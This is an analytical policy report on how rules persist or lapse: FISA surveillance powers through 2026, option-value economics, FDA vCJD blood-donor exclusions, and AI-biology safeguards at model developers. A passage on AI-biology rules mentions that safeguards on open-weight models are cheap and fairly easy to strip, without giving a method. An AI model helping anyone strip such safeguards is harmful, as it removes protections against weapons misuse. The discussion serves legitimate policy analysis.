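Congress had moved the December 2019 deadline to 15 March 2020. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the House passed a bill in the week before the new deadline to extend section 215 for three more years with modest reforms. The bill would also have ended the phone records programme. The Senate did not pass it in time, and all three powers lapsed. A law firm's newsletter, *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020), says the expiry was overlooked in the rush of coronavirus legislation, although the government had for years called the powers critical.

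In May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16. President Trump then threatened to veto it. He was angry about the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, which had relied on a different part of FISA. The House dropped its planned vote, and the bill never became law. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the three powers as expired four years later.

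The expiry of the three powers in March 2020 limited the FBI less than it might seem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2019) had pointed out that none of them was the basis for an entire collection programme, as section 702 was. The FBI also went back to the narrower records power it had before 2001, which covers businesses such as hotels and transport companies. A grandfathering clause let it keep using the lapsed powers in investigations it had opened before March 2020, and some investigations of terrorist groups stay open for many years.

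No public evidence links the lapse to an attack, and no administration has made restoring the powers a priority. This suggests that officials exaggerated when they called the powers critical, but it is harder to be sure because the grandfathering clause let investigators keep using them in investigations that began before the lapse.

### Section 702 and the dispute over searches

The Protect America Act of 2007, the predecessor to section 702, expired in February 2008 during a dispute over whether to protect phone companies from lawsuits for helping with earlier warrantless surveillance. Nearly five months later, Congress passed a law that gave the companies that protection and authorised section 702. An expiry can therefore lead to a broader power if the government's supporters prevail when Congress next legislates.

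Under section 702, the surveillance court reviews a yearly certification that sets out the government's procedures for choosing foreign targets abroad and handling what it collects, but the court doesn't approve each target. The agencies then order American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* gives the government's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. If a target writes to an American, the agencies also collect the American's side of the conversation, and the FBI can search the database for that American's name without a warrant.

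The evidence of usefulness is much stronger for section 702 than for the phone records programme. In 2014 the oversight board judged section 702 valuable for national security, and most of the law's critics in Congress want to change how the data is searched rather than end its collection. The government says more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief relies on section 702, but that figure doesn't show how often the information changed a decision.

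Renewals of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act brought limits on searches, with mixed results. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases, but government reports for the following years list no such orders. The 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law and restricted searches made only to find evidence of a crime. It also widened the range of companies that must help the government and allowed searches to vet foreign travellers. A proposal to require warrants had failed in the House on a tied vote, 212–212.

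FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law can't explain most of that drop, because the number had already fallen to about 57,000 in 2023. The FBI had tightened its own rules after the surveillance court criticised it. According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a court opinion from April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to improve its record, but the court's criticism gave it a reason to do so anyway. Searches rose in 2025, from 5,518 the year before, and Mother Jones reports that in the same year the FBI closed an office that monitored for abuses.

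### Why it lapsed in 2026

Congress missed the April 2026 deadline for a long renewal of Section 702 and passed two short extensions, the second to 12 June. Between the two extensions, on 29 April, the House voted 235–191 to renew it until April 2029. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists the House bill's terms, including monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for information about Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. The bill did not require warrants, and it carried an unrelated ban on a digital currency issued by the Federal Reserve.

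That spring, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator and political ally, as acting director of national intelligence. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support for the law collapsed. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the renewal. Bullis (2026) reports in *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* that seven Republicans voted to block debate on what was meant to be a bipartisan deal.

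The House then rejected a three-week extension by 198 votes to 218. House Democrats had said they would support no extension until Trump withdrew Pulte. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, which Locke Step, an opinion writer, attributes to the lack of a warrant requirement. The extension would have passed 217–199 if those Republicans had supported it, and it would also have passed if 11 more Democrats had voted yes.

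None of this reflected a lower threat assessment. The United States was at war with Iran that year, and the intelligence agencies were asking Congress to keep the power. Trump had opposed section 702 under President Biden and now considered it vital. Many Democrats had moved the other way because they did not trust the people who would use it. Who controls a surveillance power is a sensible concern, but it has little to do with whether the danger has fallen.

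### Why collection continues until March 2027

Surveillance under section 702 continued after the section lapsed on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 law automatically repealed the section on that date, but its grandfathering clause keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until that document expires. Members of Congress and their aides have said that the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March 2026. The order is still secret, but the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

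Communications companies must still obey the orders they received before June, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. They also keep their legal protection for complying. The precedent dates from 2008, when Yahoo challenged an order issued under the expired Protect America Act. The surveillance court ruled that the order was still binding and that the court could enforce it. The appeals court upheld the decision without addressing whether the lower court still had jurisdiction.

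The government applies for its certification every year, so if the court approves a new one shortly before a deadline, as it did in 2024 and 2026, the agencies are protected from a lapse for nearly a year. This makes a lapse less dangerous, and probably made it easier for 218 members to vote no in June, since they could block the extension without stopping any collection. But it also gives supporters less reason to compromise quickly. Jay Clayton, who now holds the intelligence post, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, but he still wanted a renewal soon in case companies stopped cooperating.

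When the certification expires, the government will generally have to seek a separate court order for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It has been getting such orders for hundreds of targets a year, so it could not use them to replace surveillance of nearly 350,000 people, many of whom would not meet the test.

On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect on the same targets. They also suggested that the agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. If section 702 lapsed and the president issued such an order, much of the surveillance might continue without the annual court review and the limits Congress wrote into the section.

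### Attempts to revive it

Congress had not restored section 702 by early December 2026. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Locke Step reports that the officials who wrote to Congress in November wanted action by 9 December. Civil liberties groups objected that members would have to choose between the defence bill and a warrant requirement, without a separate vote on warrants.

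Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify* reports that on 2 December negotiators were still discussing whether to fold the defence bill into a short-term spending bill, with government funding due to run out after 11 December. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought attaching section 702 to a larger bill was the only way to renew it that year. Senator Dick Durbin doubted it could pass at all.

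The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Jim Himes, the Democrat expected to chair the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew the law before then because the new Congress would pass "a very different 702". Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) adds that he was prepared to act in the first quarter of 2027 if they did not. The limits on a renewed power may depend on which party controls Congress at the renewal deadline.

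### Do deadlines produce real reviews?

Congress added substantial limits to the powers at four of the 18 deadlines, in 2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024. It let them lapse for more than two days at two others and renewed them with little or no change at the remaining 12.

That count understates the effect of sunset clauses because many of the short extensions were steps towards a single decision. If each run of extensions counts as part of the decision that followed, there were nine decisions. Four produced limits, two ended in a lapse and three, in 2010, 2011 and 2012, renewed a power unchanged. Six of the nine therefore changed something, although most individual deadlines passed without much effect.

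Whether Congress really reviewed the surveillance powers at each renewal depends on what a review is meant to examine. It argued seriously about privacy and the scope of the powers in nearly every round. Its best evidence on whether the powers worked came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reported on the relevant programme before the decisions of 2015, 2020 and 2024. A scandal prompted the first of those reports, and Congress used the 2015 deadline to act on it. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

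In the nine rounds, Congress never loosened a power because officials had concluded that the threat was lower. A sunset clause can end a rule whose threat has faded, but the American surveillance cases include no clear example of this. They show that a coalition of security officials and congressional leaders can lose even with a majority of the House behind it, as it had in April.

The PATRIOT Act allows a rough comparison between surveillance provisions with and without expiry dates. It put expiry dates on 16 provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and kept expiry dates on section 215 and roving wiretaps. The 14 have received much less attention since. One covers devices that record the numbers a phone calls, and Congress banned its use for bulk collection only in 2015, in the same act that renewed section 215. This supports the view that deadlines produce limits. But Congress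 had kept the dates on the provisions that worried members most, so those two would probably have attracted more criticism even without deadlines.

Canada came closer to what advocates of sunset clauses hope for. In 2001 its parliament gave the police powers to compel testimony and make preventive arrests in terrorism cases, with a five-year limit. The police hardly used them, and in February 2007 the House of Commons voted 159–124 against extending them. Opponents argued on the merits that the powers had proved unnecessary. In April 2013, shortly after the Boston Marathon bombing, Parliament restored both powers with another expiry date.

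## When keeping a rule after the threat falls is the right decision

Canada probably lost little by going six years without preventive-arrest powers, because the police had hardly used them. But if a rule takes years to rebuild and guards against a very large loss, a government that may want it later could do better to keep it despite the continuing burden. Economists first developed this argument for decisions about land and factories.

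### Paying to keep a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a landowner who can either develop her land or preserve it. She can't undo development, and she won't know until later what the preserved land is worth.

In an invented example, developing the land brings $100 million in future benefits. If she preserves it, it will turn out to be worth either $160 million or $20 million, with equal chances, and she will know which in a year. If she has to settle the matter today, she compares $100 million with an average of $90 million and develops. If she waits, she will preserve the land in the good case and develop it in the bad one, which is worth $130 million on average. The extra $30 million is the option value, which is what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known, when reversing a decision is costly:

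option value = (average value of choosing after learning) − (value of the best choice made now)

It can't be negative, because an owner who has learned something can still choose what she would have chosen anyway.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to a firm deciding whether to build a factory. They compared the firm's right to wait with a call option, which lets an investor buy a share at a fixed price but does not oblige her to. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that their version is equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the two. Arrow and Fisher's version measures the value of the information, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the value of waiting after subtracting its cost. If the landowner would earn $10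 million by developing a year earlier, the information is still worth $30 million, but waiting gains her only $20 million. The second figure matters more for a security rule because the public bears the rule's burdens while officials wait.

### Two thresholds

Suppose the assessed chance of the attack that the invented $50 million rule guards against has fallen from 1% to 0.1% a year. The rule now loses $30 million a year. Suppose also that restoring it after repeal would cost $100 million and take two years, and that the public would lose $150 million in net benefit in each of those years. If the threat came back after repeal, the total cost would be $400 million. Keeping the rule for one more year is therefore right if

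(chance that the threat returns within the year) × $400 million > $30 million

which means a chance above 7.5%. The answer changes quickly with the time needed to restore the rule.

| Time to restore the rule | Cost if the threat returns after repeal | Keep the rule if the chance of return exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 30% |
| One year | $250 million | 12% |
| Two years | $400 million | 7.5% |
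| Four years | $700 million | 4.3% |

An official who puts the chance that the threat will return at 10% should keep the rule if restoring it takes two years and drop it if restoring it takes one. She can also shorten the delay, for instance by keeping a list of trained staff or by having a bill ready to introduce, as Britain did with its 28-day detention limit.

By the same reasoning, it takes a higher threat to justify adopting a rule than to justify keeping it. With a 10% chance of return, keeping the rule avoids an expected loss of $40 million a year, so it is worth keeping until its costs exceed its benefits by more than $40 million a year, which happens when the yearly chance of attack falls below 0.05%. A country without the rule would have to pay the $100 million to set it up. If its officials expected the danger to last five years, the rule would have to save $70 million a year,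 which requires a 0.35% yearly chance of attack.

Between 0.05% and 0.35%, then, a country should keep the rule if it already has it but not adopt it if it doesn't. A government that adopted the rule at 0.35% and kept it at 0.1% would have made the right choice both times, though an observer might call that a ratchet.

This gap is sometimes reversed. Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, confirmed that a firm should wait for better prospects before starting a research project than a simple profit calculation suggests. But when the research results are unpredictable, the firm may do best to abandon the project early, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

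### Three more reasons to wait

The lower threat assessment may be wrong, and a few quiet years do little to confirm it. Suppose officials think that the yearly chance of attack is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Ten years without an attack would be 90% likely at the higher figure and 99% likely at the lower one, so after ten quiet years they should still give the higher figure a 48% chance. If wrongly dropping the rule costs $150 million a year and wrongly keeping it costs $30 million, they should keep it unless they are at least five-sixths sure of the lower figure. It would take about 178 quiet years to make them that sure without other evidence, such as what captured plotters say or whether a group can still obtain the weapon, so they need that evidence too.

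The rule may itself have lowered the threat, and whether that justifies keeping it depends on the share of attacks it stops. If the annual chance of attack with the rule in force is 0.1%, a rule that stops one in five attacks has lowered that chance from 0.125% and saves $25 million a year, half of its $50 million cost. A rule that stops half of attacks has lowered the chance from 0.2% and saves $100 million a year. The rule breaks even if it stops one-third of attacks, so an agency that wants to cite a low threat as proof of its rule's success has to show that the rule stops at least that share.

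Finally, plotters who gave up a method because of a rule may return to it after repeal, and some may wait for repeal. If repeal raised the chance of attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, the invented rule would be worth keeping. But counting only this response overstates the case for a rule, because attackers can also respond to a rule in force by choosing another target. If half of the plotters it stopped did equal damage elsewhere, the invented rule would remove only 10% of the expected loss, and the chance of attack needed to justify it would double to 0.5%.

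### Why these arguments need a limit

Any threat might return, so officials can use the same arguments to defend any rule forever. Those arguments hold only if officials never revise their estimates. Suppose they put the chance of return at 10% a year because the threat last came back about ten years ago. If each quiet year adds one to the ten, the estimate falls to one in 14, or 7.1%, after four more years, and they should drop the rule. They can learn more from quiet years here than when estimating the chance of an attack that might come once a century, because they expect this threat to return about once a decade. If they instead hold the estimate at 10% and keep the rule for 20 years, it will have cost the public $600 million, more than the $400 million loss it was meant to insure against. Some or all of that cost may be in queues that no budget records.

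The option argument also depends on officials being able to drop the rule next year. Blame, lobbying and the need for a new law may prevent that. Suppose keeping the rule this year brings a 10% chance that it will stay needlessly for ten more years. That adds $30 million to the expected cost of waiting, and the chance of the threat returning must then be 15%, rather than 7.5%, to justify keeping the rule. Economists who study pollution face a similar conflict, because irreversible damage is a reason to regulate sooner but unrecoverable regulatory costs are a reason to wait.

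Officials also rarely say what evidence would change their minds. This undermines the option argument in particular because, as Fisher points out, postponing a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker will learn something by waiting. Keeping an unused power in reserve can be sensible, but if Congress had made the phone records authority permanent in 2019, no one would have had to check later whether it was useful.

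### The break-even test and its critics

Mueller and Stewart's break-even calculation is one answer to this problem, because a critic can do it without the agency's secret threat assessment. Once a critic shows that the invented rule breaks even only if the yearly chance of an attack is at least one in 400, its defenders have to either say they believe an attack is that likely or explain why the rule is worth keeping even if it isn't. The option argument is one such explanation, and outsiders can check its numbers, including the time needed to restore the rule.

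One objection to the break-even formula is that it counts all losses of the same expected size equally. People may reasonably pay more to avoid one $100 billion disaster than a thousand losses of $100 million each. If the public would pay twice the expected loss to avoid the disaster, the break-even chance halves to one in 800. The formula also requires an estimate of how much the rule reduces risk. Nobody has measured this for many rules, so a defender can always propose a higher figure.

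Overlap between rules also makes the decision difficult. Suppose two rules each cost $50 million a year and each stops one attack in five, and the yearly chance of attack without either is 0.28%. With one rule in place, adding the other saves only $45 million a year, because it can stop only attacks that the first one misses. A reviewer who tests each rule while assuming the other will stay would drop both. But either rule alone would save $56 million a year, so she should keep one. Reviewers should test related rules together, though this takes longer and is easier to put off.

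These objections are reasons to publish the assumptions behind the number, not to do without it. Two people who disagree about the rule can then find out which assumption they disagree on.

### American blood and British beef

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American blood banks, kept one set of restrictions for 23 years and then explained why it lifted them. In 1996 Britain reported a new fatal brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which people probably caught by eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease". No blood test for it existed, and infected people could go years without symptoms. According to Ponte (2006), in *Insights into the Management of Emerging Infections*, early forecasts of the epidemic's size ranged from 75 people to 13.7 million.

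Nobody knew of anyone who had caught vCJD from a transfusion. But in 1983 the FDA had decided not to call for the removal of plasma products from donors with AIDS, and tens of thousands of people with haemophilia caught the disease from contaminated products. Five of the six current or former US health officials Ponte interviewed thought vCJD in blood would probably have received much less attention without that history. One said it still affected decisions about blood "every minute of every day". Fear of blame was clearly part of the reason for the exclusions, but the officials had also learned from a real disaster.

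The Red Cross estimated that turning away everyone who had visited Britain between 1984 and 1990 would reduce donations by 11.7%, so the FDA excluded only people who had spent a long time there.

| Date | What the FDA knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No known infection from a transfusion | Excluded people who had spent six months or more in Britain from 1980 to 1996 |
| 2002 | Mad cow disease had spread in Europe | Cut the limit for Britain to three months, and excluded people who had spent five years in Europe or six months on US bases there |
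| 2003–2004 | Britain reported the first probable infection from a transfusion | Kept the exclusions |
| 2010 | British deaths had fallen since 2000, but French cases had increased | Added people who had received a transfusion in France |
| 2015 | Its own model ranked countries by risk | Made no change |
| 2020 | The same model, and wider filtering of white blood cells | Dropped the exclusions for most of Europe and the US bases |
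| 2022 | British models put the remaining risk close to zero | Dropped the exclusions for Britain, Ireland and France |

FDA's *Revised Preventive Measures to Reduce the Possible Risk of Transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob* (2010) gives the estimates behind the early decisions. The 2002 rules were expected to reduce the number of donors by 4.6% to 5.3% and remove 72% of the risk that remained after 1999, for a total reduction in risk of 90%. The FDA's advisory committee endorsed them by ten votes to seven. The risk percentages measured donors' exposure to infected beef, weighted by country, and not the number of infections the rules would prevent, so nobody could have used them in the break-even formula.

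Excluding these donors was a real loss. *Using Basic Ethical Principles to Evaluate Safety Efforts in Transfusion Medicine* reports that up to 10% of donors could be turned away in large coastal cities. It also reports that many of those excluded had begun giving blood during basic military training and were committed repeat donors, who tend to have lower rates of infectious disease.

There were good reasons to keep the exclusions after British cases peaked in 2000. Eighteen of the British patients had given blood that doctors traced to 67 people, and four of those recipients probably caught the infection from it. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) reports that 152 of the 153 patients genetically tested by the end of 2009 carried the same variant of one gene. People with other variants might simply take longer to fall ill,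 and a related disease, kuru, had sometimes taken more than 50 years to appear. A survey of stored British appendixes found signs of infection in three of 11,246. If the FDA had lifted the exclusions too soon, it could have restored them within months, but it might not have learned of its mistake for years.

The cause of the decline was also fairly clear. Britain had kept infected material out of food since 1996, so the FDA could drop its exclusions without removing the measure that had lowered the threat.

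FDA's *Recommendations to Reduce the Possible Risk of Transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2022) explains the final step. Britain had been importing plasma for some patients, including everyone born after 1995. British modellers estimated that ending this and similar precautions might cause one or two extra cases of vCJD over the next 50 years, and Britain stopped importing plasma for transfusion in 2021. The FDA checked the model, accepted it, and reasoned that the risk from Ireland and France must be lower because they had far fewer cases. It also acknowledged that its own earlier model had never estimated the absolute risk. The British figure is not an estimate for American patients, but because Britain had the most cases, it is a reasonable guide to how small the risk had become.

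British experience with red blood cells supports the decision. British hospitals kept using cells from British donors while American blood banks turned such donors away. The last infection that Britain linked to a transfusion was in 2006, and it involved blood whose white cells had not been filtered out. American blood banks now filter white cells from 97% of red-cell units.

The FDA could still turn out to be wrong. In *Heterogeneous transfusion risk linked to variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, Rontard, Mikol and colleagues (2026) note that no new cases have appeared anywhere since 2016, but that silent infections in Britain may be 100 times as common as cases of the disease. They consider these carriers a continuing concern as countries lift their exclusions.

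### Signs that a delay is justified

One sign that keeping a rule is the right decision is that officials say in advance what would change their minds. The FDA wrote that it expected to reconsider its donor exclusions as other countries protected their food and the disease declined in their cattle. Officials should also keep measuring the rule's drawbacks. The FDA used surveys of donors' travel to estimate how many donors it would lose, and in 2004 its committee advised against extra exclusions partly because they might reduce the blood supply.

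A rule is also more worth keeping if it would be hard to bring back. The TSA could probably restore the shoe rule almost as fast as it ended it, so keeping it in case the threat returned made little sense. The case for keeping the chemical standards is much stronger, because CISA would struggle to restart inspections without the staff it has lost.

Another sign that an agency is following the evidence is that it changes a rule in parts. The FDA dropped the lower-risk countries first and kept the three that accounted for most of the danger. An agency that defends every part of an old rule equally strongly is probably not following the evidence.

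The last sign is how soon officials act once they have the evidence, and the FDA did less well on this. It discussed its model with the advisory committee in June 2015 but did not drop any exclusions until April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Checking the model may explain the first two years, since it was published in a journal in 2017. AABB (2022), the association of blood banks, describes the 2022 decision as the latest of many since the early pandemic that let more people give blood. In *Learn More About FDA's Updated Guidance on vCJD* (2022), America's Blood Centers likewise welcomed more donors "at a critical time". This suggests that a shortage of blood, rather than any new fact about the disease, determined when the FDA acted. A fixed date for reviewing the model might have let people who had lived in most of Europe give blood about three years earlier.

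## AI-biology rules now in force, and which way the threat assessments have moved

The FDA lifted its last vCJD exclusions two decades after British cases peaked. By contrast, published assessments of the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon have mostly risen, though companies have still loosened some of their rules. AI seems to help untrained people in a laboratory less than experts expected, but the help it could give trained, well-funded teams looks larger than it did a year ago.

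### What untrained people managed in a laboratory

The best evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks to work alone on five harmless tasks that use skills useful in both medicine and weapons development. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

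The main measure was whether a volunteer finished the three core tasks. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted the result.

| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast implies about 21 finishers with AI and nine without. The trial had four and five.

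Too few participants finished for the trial to show that AI made no difference. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The result rules out the forecast that a quarter of novices would finish with AI's help, but not the possibility that AI doubles a small chance of finishing.

Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. More of its members succeeded at one of the tasks (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and they did so about six days sooner. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

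This factor matters for the break-even formula, because a safeguard on an AI model can remove only the part of the risk that AI adds. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *u*, then

largest share of the risk a safeguard can remove = (*u* − 1) / *u*

If the model makes attackers 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a perfect safeguard removes 29% of the risk from those who would otherwise use the model. At a factor of 2.62 it removes 62%, and at 1 or below it removes nothing. The share could be much larger if the advantage compounds. Five steps, each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, would multiply the chance of completing all of them by 5.4. In the trial, the estimated factor for the whole three-task core was only 1.3, so there was no sign of compounding, though nine finishers are too few to be sure.

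The trial was easier than real life in that volunteers did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory. But people who are better at using AI might do better than these volunteers did, since 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to look at, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. AI models already outscored experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, so the volunteers seem to have had trouble getting accurate answers and turning them into working experiments.

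Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also studied novices, but on computer-based tasks, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). By October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### What the developers report

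In July 2025, during Hong's trial, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology. Under the company's policy, a model at that level could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Hong's trial, which used models of roughly the same generation, suggests that the rating was somewhat cautious.

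Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk in its Claude models. A model crosses CB-1 if it could help people make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help them make novel ones. In June 2026 the company released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of vetted users. According to *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's safety report on the release, the model is past CB-1 but not CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

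Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk tier, so the company kept the same safeguards. Anthropic judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons. According to these assessments, the serious help goes to teams that already have skill and money, which is compatible with Hong's result.

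The second threshold had recently changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, compares the wordings. The old one concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. It took effect on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the company judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold. The company also found that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds close to the old wording, so Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold in April. Britain's published terrorism threat level stayed at "substantial" or above for years when it might have fallen, whereas Anthropic's label has stayed the same while the capability behind it has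 grown.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the company's conclusion depends on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The latest automated test the reviewers knew of for the second threshold was from May.

In September Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked them. That these users were scientists rather than novices fits the developers' view of where the danger lies. But Anthropic itself decided which cases were worrying, and work that could support a weapon could often support a medicine too.

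A developer has reasons to bias its assessment in either direction, since a frightening report makes its model look capable and a reassuring one makes the model easier to release. *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (Summarised Essays, 2026) summarises an essay in which an anonymous biologist accuses the company of fear-mongering and publishing poor research. The biologist also argues that all technology can do harm, so Anthropic has to show that AI in biology has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. That is a fair demand, and nobody has met it with public data. Hong's trial cannot settle the question either, because it did not test experts.

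### Official and independent assessments

Government assessments add little about AI itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the 2026 annual threat assessment, in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes and that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". The assessment establishes that some people would want help with such weapons, but not how much help a chatbot would give them.

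Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that an attacker has to get through many stages after obtaining information. Researchers can't realistically test the whole path, so they test parts of it. Her team found that several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were quite comparable to the leading commercial ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly easy.

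This finding affects the value of the rules as well as the size of the threat. If an attacker can get nearly the same help from a model with no working safeguards, a company that filters its own model removes much less of the risk. In the formula, *u* would then measure only how much better the company's model is than the best free substitute. Anthropic claims that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities available nowhere else. This claim and RAND's finding could both be true, since RAND tested only a few models and Fable 5 was new, but the company's advantage may not last long. If it disappears, a reviewer could have good reason to drop the company's filter even though the threat was higher than ever.

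Better evidence may come from Britain. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to speed up medical research and make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

On present evidence, AI-biology rules don't meet the first condition for a ratchet. The estimate of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory has come in below forecasts, but it is only one part of the overall assessment and the estimate most likely to be out of date.

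### Who made the rules and who can loosen them

| Rule | Who set it | Stated ground | Expiry or review date | Who can loosen it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on biology questions to Claude models | Anthropic | A model could help someone make a weapon | None announced | Anthropic |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Catastrophic risks from AI | No expiry; the company revises it when it chooses | Anthropic |
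| Vetted access to models for biology | OpenAI | Tools for medical research could also help with harmful work | None announced | OpenAI |
| Executive order on biological research, May 2025 | President Trump | Laboratory accidents and weak oversight | No expiry | The president |
| Policy on high-risk life sciences research, July 2026 | White House | Some research has risks that outweigh its benefits | Review at least every four years | White House |
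| Screening of synthetic DNA orders, as a condition of federal research money | White House, 2024 | Dangerous sequences could reach people who would misuse them | Review at least every four years, under the May 2025 order | White House |
| EU duties on the most capable general-purpose AI models | European Parliament and Council | Large-scale risks, including help with weapons | First full review of the law by August 2029 | Nobody, though the European Commission can adjust which models the duties cover |
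| California's SB 53 | State legislature and governor | Catastrophic risk, including help with biological weapons | Yearly recommendations on definitions from 2027 | Nobody, but companies can rewrite the safety plans they must follow |
| New York's RAISE Act | State legislature and governor | Much the same as California's | No expiry; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nobody |

None of these rules has a sunset clause, so they would all continue if no one acted, whereas Section 702 would have lapsed years ago if Congress had not renewed it. But a single company or the White House can loosen six of the nine without anyone else's permission, which was never true of the surveillance powers.

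The laws depend more on the companies than the table suggests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company safety policies served as a foundation for the California, New York and EU laws. California requires a large developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer that loosens its framework also loosens part of its legal duty.

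Much of the protection in the table also depends on voluntary action. No law made the company block the five scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Federal rules on screening DNA orders likewise rely on funding conditions. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would tell the Commerce Department to write binding regulations instead. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check both the orders and the customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). If the bill passed, the White House could no longer loosen screening just by rewriting its funding terms.

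### The executive order and its late replacement

The executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), responded to concerns about "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more harmful, rather than to AI. It criticises the Biden administration for allowing such research with too little oversight. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), attributes the 1977 Russian flu, and probably COVID-19, to laboratory incidents. Scientists still dispute the claim about COVID-19.

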